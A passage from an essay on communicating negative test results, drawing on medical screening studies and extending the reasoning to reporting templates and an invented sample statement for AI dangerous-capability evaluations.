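Negative results may not be the cause. Among the Norwegians who attended screening, people with a positive finding improved less than people with a negative one, and false reassurance should have produced the opposite. Perhaps the offer of screening made people feel that someone was looking after their health, whatever their result. The diabetes study could easily have missed a small effect of this kind, because it asked about intentions over 15 months, while the Norwegian study asked about behaviour over several years.

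People who learn that their genetic risk is low don't seem to relax much either, although the evidence is thin. In 2013 Richard Grant and colleagues reported a trial in which overweight Americans joined a 12-week diabetes prevention programme. Before the programme began, 32 learned that their polygenic score was in the lowest quarter, and 34 had no genetic test. The two groups had similar motivation, attendance and weight loss. The trial was so small that it could have missed a difference of several pounds, and everyone in it had already agreed to join a prevention programme.

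*Using web-based familial risk information for diabetes prevention*, a Dutch randomised trial, gave overweight people information about family history. Among those with no family history of diabetes, the information did not affect how they perceived their risk or their efforts to reduce it. Neither trial tested a result like eMERGE's "not at high risk", which covers people with above-average scores as well as people with very low ones.

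### New symptoms and the next screen

Delay in seeing a doctor about a symptom can do much more harm than a small change in diet. Petticrew and colleagues describe a model of a woman with a 1 cm breast tumour that doubles every two months and that a mammogram misses. She lives for another 3.5 years if she sees a doctor when the tumour reaches 2 cm and she can feel it, but dies about a year earlier if her negative result persuades her to wait for the next screen. This is only a calculation, but it shows how screening could leave a patient worse off than no screening.

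Some patients do describe delays like this. Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England who had bowel cancer diagnosed after a negative stool test. They generally took the result as an "all clear". When symptoms began, most didn't suspect cancer, and many never thought about the test. Some who did remember it said it had led them to wait. One woman thought she had a fissure and reasoned that the screening would have shown anything worse. The result was usually one reason among several. Others included a family holiday and a spouse who needed care.

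These interviews can't show how common such delays are. Everyone in the study had cancer, and the researchers had no unscreened patients for comparison.

de Gelder, van As and colleagues (2008), in *Breast cancer screening*, did make that comparison, at a clinic in Rotterdam. Of 32 breast cancer patients who had attended screening and later noticed symptoms, 31.2% waited at least 30 days before seeing a doctor. The figure was 31.0% among 42 patients who had never attended. With so few patients, though, the true difference could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. Family doctors did not seem complacent about the screened women, who reached the clinic a median of seven days after their first appointment, compared with six for the others.

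*Severity and risk factors of interval breast cancer in Queensland, Australia* found that cancers diagnosed within two years of a negative mammogram had 25% lower odds of being late-stage than cancers that other women found through symptoms. This is some evidence that negative mammograms don't often cause long delays, since delays would tend to make the cancers found afterwards more advanced. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a recent negative mammogram makes it less likely that a large tumour was already there, and women who attend screening may also be quicker to see a doctor.

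The clearest accounts of delay in seeking help come from people who had a symptom, went to a doctor and were told it wasn't cancer. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’*, a review of mostly interview studies, found that some of these patients later blamed new symptoms on the earlier harmless diagnosis. Others had felt unsupported the first time and were reluctant to go back. In *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, a 65-year-old woman said she had not sought advice about persistent gut symptoms because a colonoscopy seven years earlier had reassured her.

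These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different patients and methods. A healthy person's negative screen doesn't explain any symptom, and she may have forgotten it by the time one appears. But a patient whose doctor has examined a lump and called it harmless already has an explanation if she finds another. A comparison of average delays can miss a few very long ones, while interviews can show how a delay happened but not how often such delays occur.

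Negative results don't seem to discourage people from returning for the next screen. Petticrew and colleagues cite English breast screening figures for 1994–95, when 75% of women invited for the first time attended, compared with 90% of those who had attended before, most of whom must have had a negative result. The 90% suggests that few women stay away because of a negative result. It doesn't prove that a negative result encourages them to return, because these women had already shown that they were willing to attend.

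### Lawsuits and public confidence

Petticrew and colleagues found better evidence of legal costs than of carelessness. Between 1990 and March 1998 the Medical Defence Union, which insures British doctors, opened 82 claims files involving false negatives. It had paid out £63,000 and set aside £1.1 million for cases still open. In 1998 a Scottish health board had to pay £300,000 to the parents of a child with Down's syndrome after a missed diagnosis.

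The review also found wide agreement that missed cases damage public confidence in screening, but little data to support this. Ireland's CervicalCheck controversy is a later example. Staff can lose confidence too. In 1995 a hospital in Great Yarmouth rechecked its cervical slides and identified one substandard screener. In the following years, its other screeners reported an unusually high number of slides as inadequate or borderline, which means repeat tests for healthy women.

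In an Australian survey of 835 people, about half thought a good screening test should find at least 95% of cases. Yet 58% opposed compensation for missed cases, most often because the patients would have been warned. A clinic therefore has a reason to print warnings even if they don't help patients make better decisions.

### Relief and what warnings do to it

Relief is one of the benefits people want from a test. In studies that asked people how much they would pay for cystic fibrosis carrier screening, the prospect of reassurance from a negative result strongly influenced their answers. In the Norwegian pilot study *Do no harm*, people answered questions about anxiety when they were invited to bowel screening and again when they received the result. Anxiety fell among those with negative results. The invitation itself may have raised their anxiety, in which case the result may only have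 returned it to its earlier level.

Suppose the 830 people with negative results in the original two-by-two table all receive a letter. The 810 who are well benefit from relief, and it does them no medical harm at present. The 20 who are ill may also feel better for a while, but they could be seriously harmed if they ignore a symptom. A vague warning such as "no test is perfect" will worry some of the 830 without telling any of them what to do. An instruction to see a doctor about any new lump, even if it appears next week, barely reduces the relief and is most useful to the 20 who are ill.

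Even a clear instruction won't always work. One man whom Barnett and colleagues interviewed was reassured by several negative results while he had symptoms, though he later acknowledged that the letter clearly said to see a doctor about them. There was also some sign that people remembered the letter better if they had taken the test recently, so a clinic might do more good by repeating the instruction between screens than by adding warnings to the first letter.

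Petticrew and colleagues note that emphasising a test's limits could also reduce attendance, including among people who would benefit. That isn't a good reason to hide the residual risk, because people need to know that risk to decide whether they want the test.

### "No cancer found" or a number

"No cancer found" accurately describes many test results, but people can easily read it as "no cancer". In the focus groups described in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, some people knew that a negative result left a risk of cancer, while others were surprised to learn this.

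Explaining the risk helps, but some people still misunderstand a negative result. In a study of cystic fibrosis carrier testing, people received written and spoken explanations of what each result meant. Three months later, 17% of those with a negative result believed they had no risk of having an affected child. Understanding had worsened among people who tested negative since they received their results, but had not changed among those who tested positive.

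Few experiments have compared different wordings of a negative result. Guidance on cervical screening by Joan Austoker and colleagues recommends telling women that a normal result means low risk, not no risk. Theresa Marteau and colleagues compared describing risk in words with giving it as a number for pregnant women who had negative results from Down's syndrome screening. Petticrew and colleagues report from their preliminary analysis that women may understand a numerical risk better than a phrase such as "low risk".

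The choice of number matters too. In a New Zealand survey, people were most willing to have cancer screening when they read about its benefit as a relative reduction in risk. They were least willing when they read how many people must be screened to save one life. The Galleri results in the NHS trial could produce three equally true statements:

- Of people with a "no signal" result, 98.9% had no cancer diagnosis within a year.
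- A "no signal" result lowered the risk of a diagnosis by about 30%.
- A "no signal" result lowered the risk from about 15 in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000.

The first makes the test sound almost perfect, and the second leaves out how small the risk was to begin with. The third is the best choice for a letter because it gives the risk before and after the test.

### What a report should contain

A reader needs eight things to judge a negative result. Kaur has proposed a template of 22 fields for safety tests of AI models, and it covers most of them:

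| What the report should state | Nearest fields in Kaur's template |
|---|---|
| What was tested and how | Type of harm, threat and testing procedure |
| Number of independent trials | Trial unit, sample size and correlation between trials |
| Measured sensitivity | Success rate on a positive control |
| Base rate | Prior odds |
| Residual risk | No separate field, but it follows from the prior odds and the likelihood ratio |
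| Cost ratio | Loss ratio |
| What was not tested | Partly covered, by the distance from real use and the success of unfamiliar attacks |
| Expiry date | None |

Kaur also asks how often the procedure flags acceptable models. A medical report should include the equivalent figure, specificity. Another useful field is the strongest claim the test can support. If the harm is probably too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

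The reporting template corrects the sample size for the number of responses to each prompt, but not for similar prompts. A report should therefore also include the number of prompts that came from each prompt template.

Kaur claims that developers already have all the data the template requires. They do have the numbers of prompts and failures, which makes it harder to excuse leaving them out of reports. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result on a yes-or-no measure of harm that was reported with both exact numbers. But Kaur is too optimistic about sensitivity, since developers may have no positive control for the most dangerous capabilities.

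The base rate and the cost ratio will often be matters of judgment, so a developer can give a range for each to avoid suggesting false precision. A reader who disagrees can then substitute her own figures, which she can't do if the report says only that the risk is "low". Kaur also wants developers to publish their decision criteria before the test. Otherwise a developer could see the result first and then choose a cost ratio that justifies release.

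### A statement for a patient

The woman with the negative laboratory test could receive this letter. It assumes that a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan and that 1% of healthy women develop the disease each year.

> Your blood test found no signs of the disease. About 100 in 1,000 women like you have it. Among those who get your result from a single test, about 24 in 1,000 have it. You do not need a scan now. We offer one when the risk is above 50 in 1,000, because we think missing the disease is about 19 times as bad as having a scan you don't need. If you see this differently, please talk to us. The test does not check for other diseases, and it cannot tell whether you will develop this one later. Please have another test in two and a half years. If you notice a lump, bleeding or unexplained weight loss before then, see a doctor straight away, even though this result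 was negative.

The 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity can go on the back for the patient's doctor, because the patient could easily mistake the 20% miss rate for her own risk.

### A statement for an AI model

An AI developer's statement can be more technical, since its readers include regulators and other testers. This one describes an invented evaluation:

> The model completed none of 30 tasks that simulate an unaided attack on a company network. Testers made ten attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so these 300 attempts may be equivalent to as few as 30 independent trials. In that case, the model's success rate on similar tasks could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The same procedure detected the capability in 17 of 20 models known to have it, and wrongly reported it in 1 of 20 models known to lack it.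 Based on the results of earlier models, we put the chance that this model had the capability at 10% before the test. We now put it at 1.7%, or nearly 4% if the procedure's miss rate is as high as the control results allow. We are keeping our restrictions because we consider a missed danger 99 times as bad as an unnecessary restriction, and so would lift them only if the risk were below 1%. We did not test fine-tuned versions, networks with active defenders or industrial equipment. These figures expire in three months, or as soon as anyone changes the model's training, tools or token limit.

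Most of the expense comes from the control models. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt for runs of this length. At that rate, testing the new model would cost about $3,000 and testing the 40 controls about $120,000, plus the cost of building them. If a developer can't build controls for a capability, it should write "not measured" in place of the 17 out of 20 and explain where its estimate of the miss rate came from.
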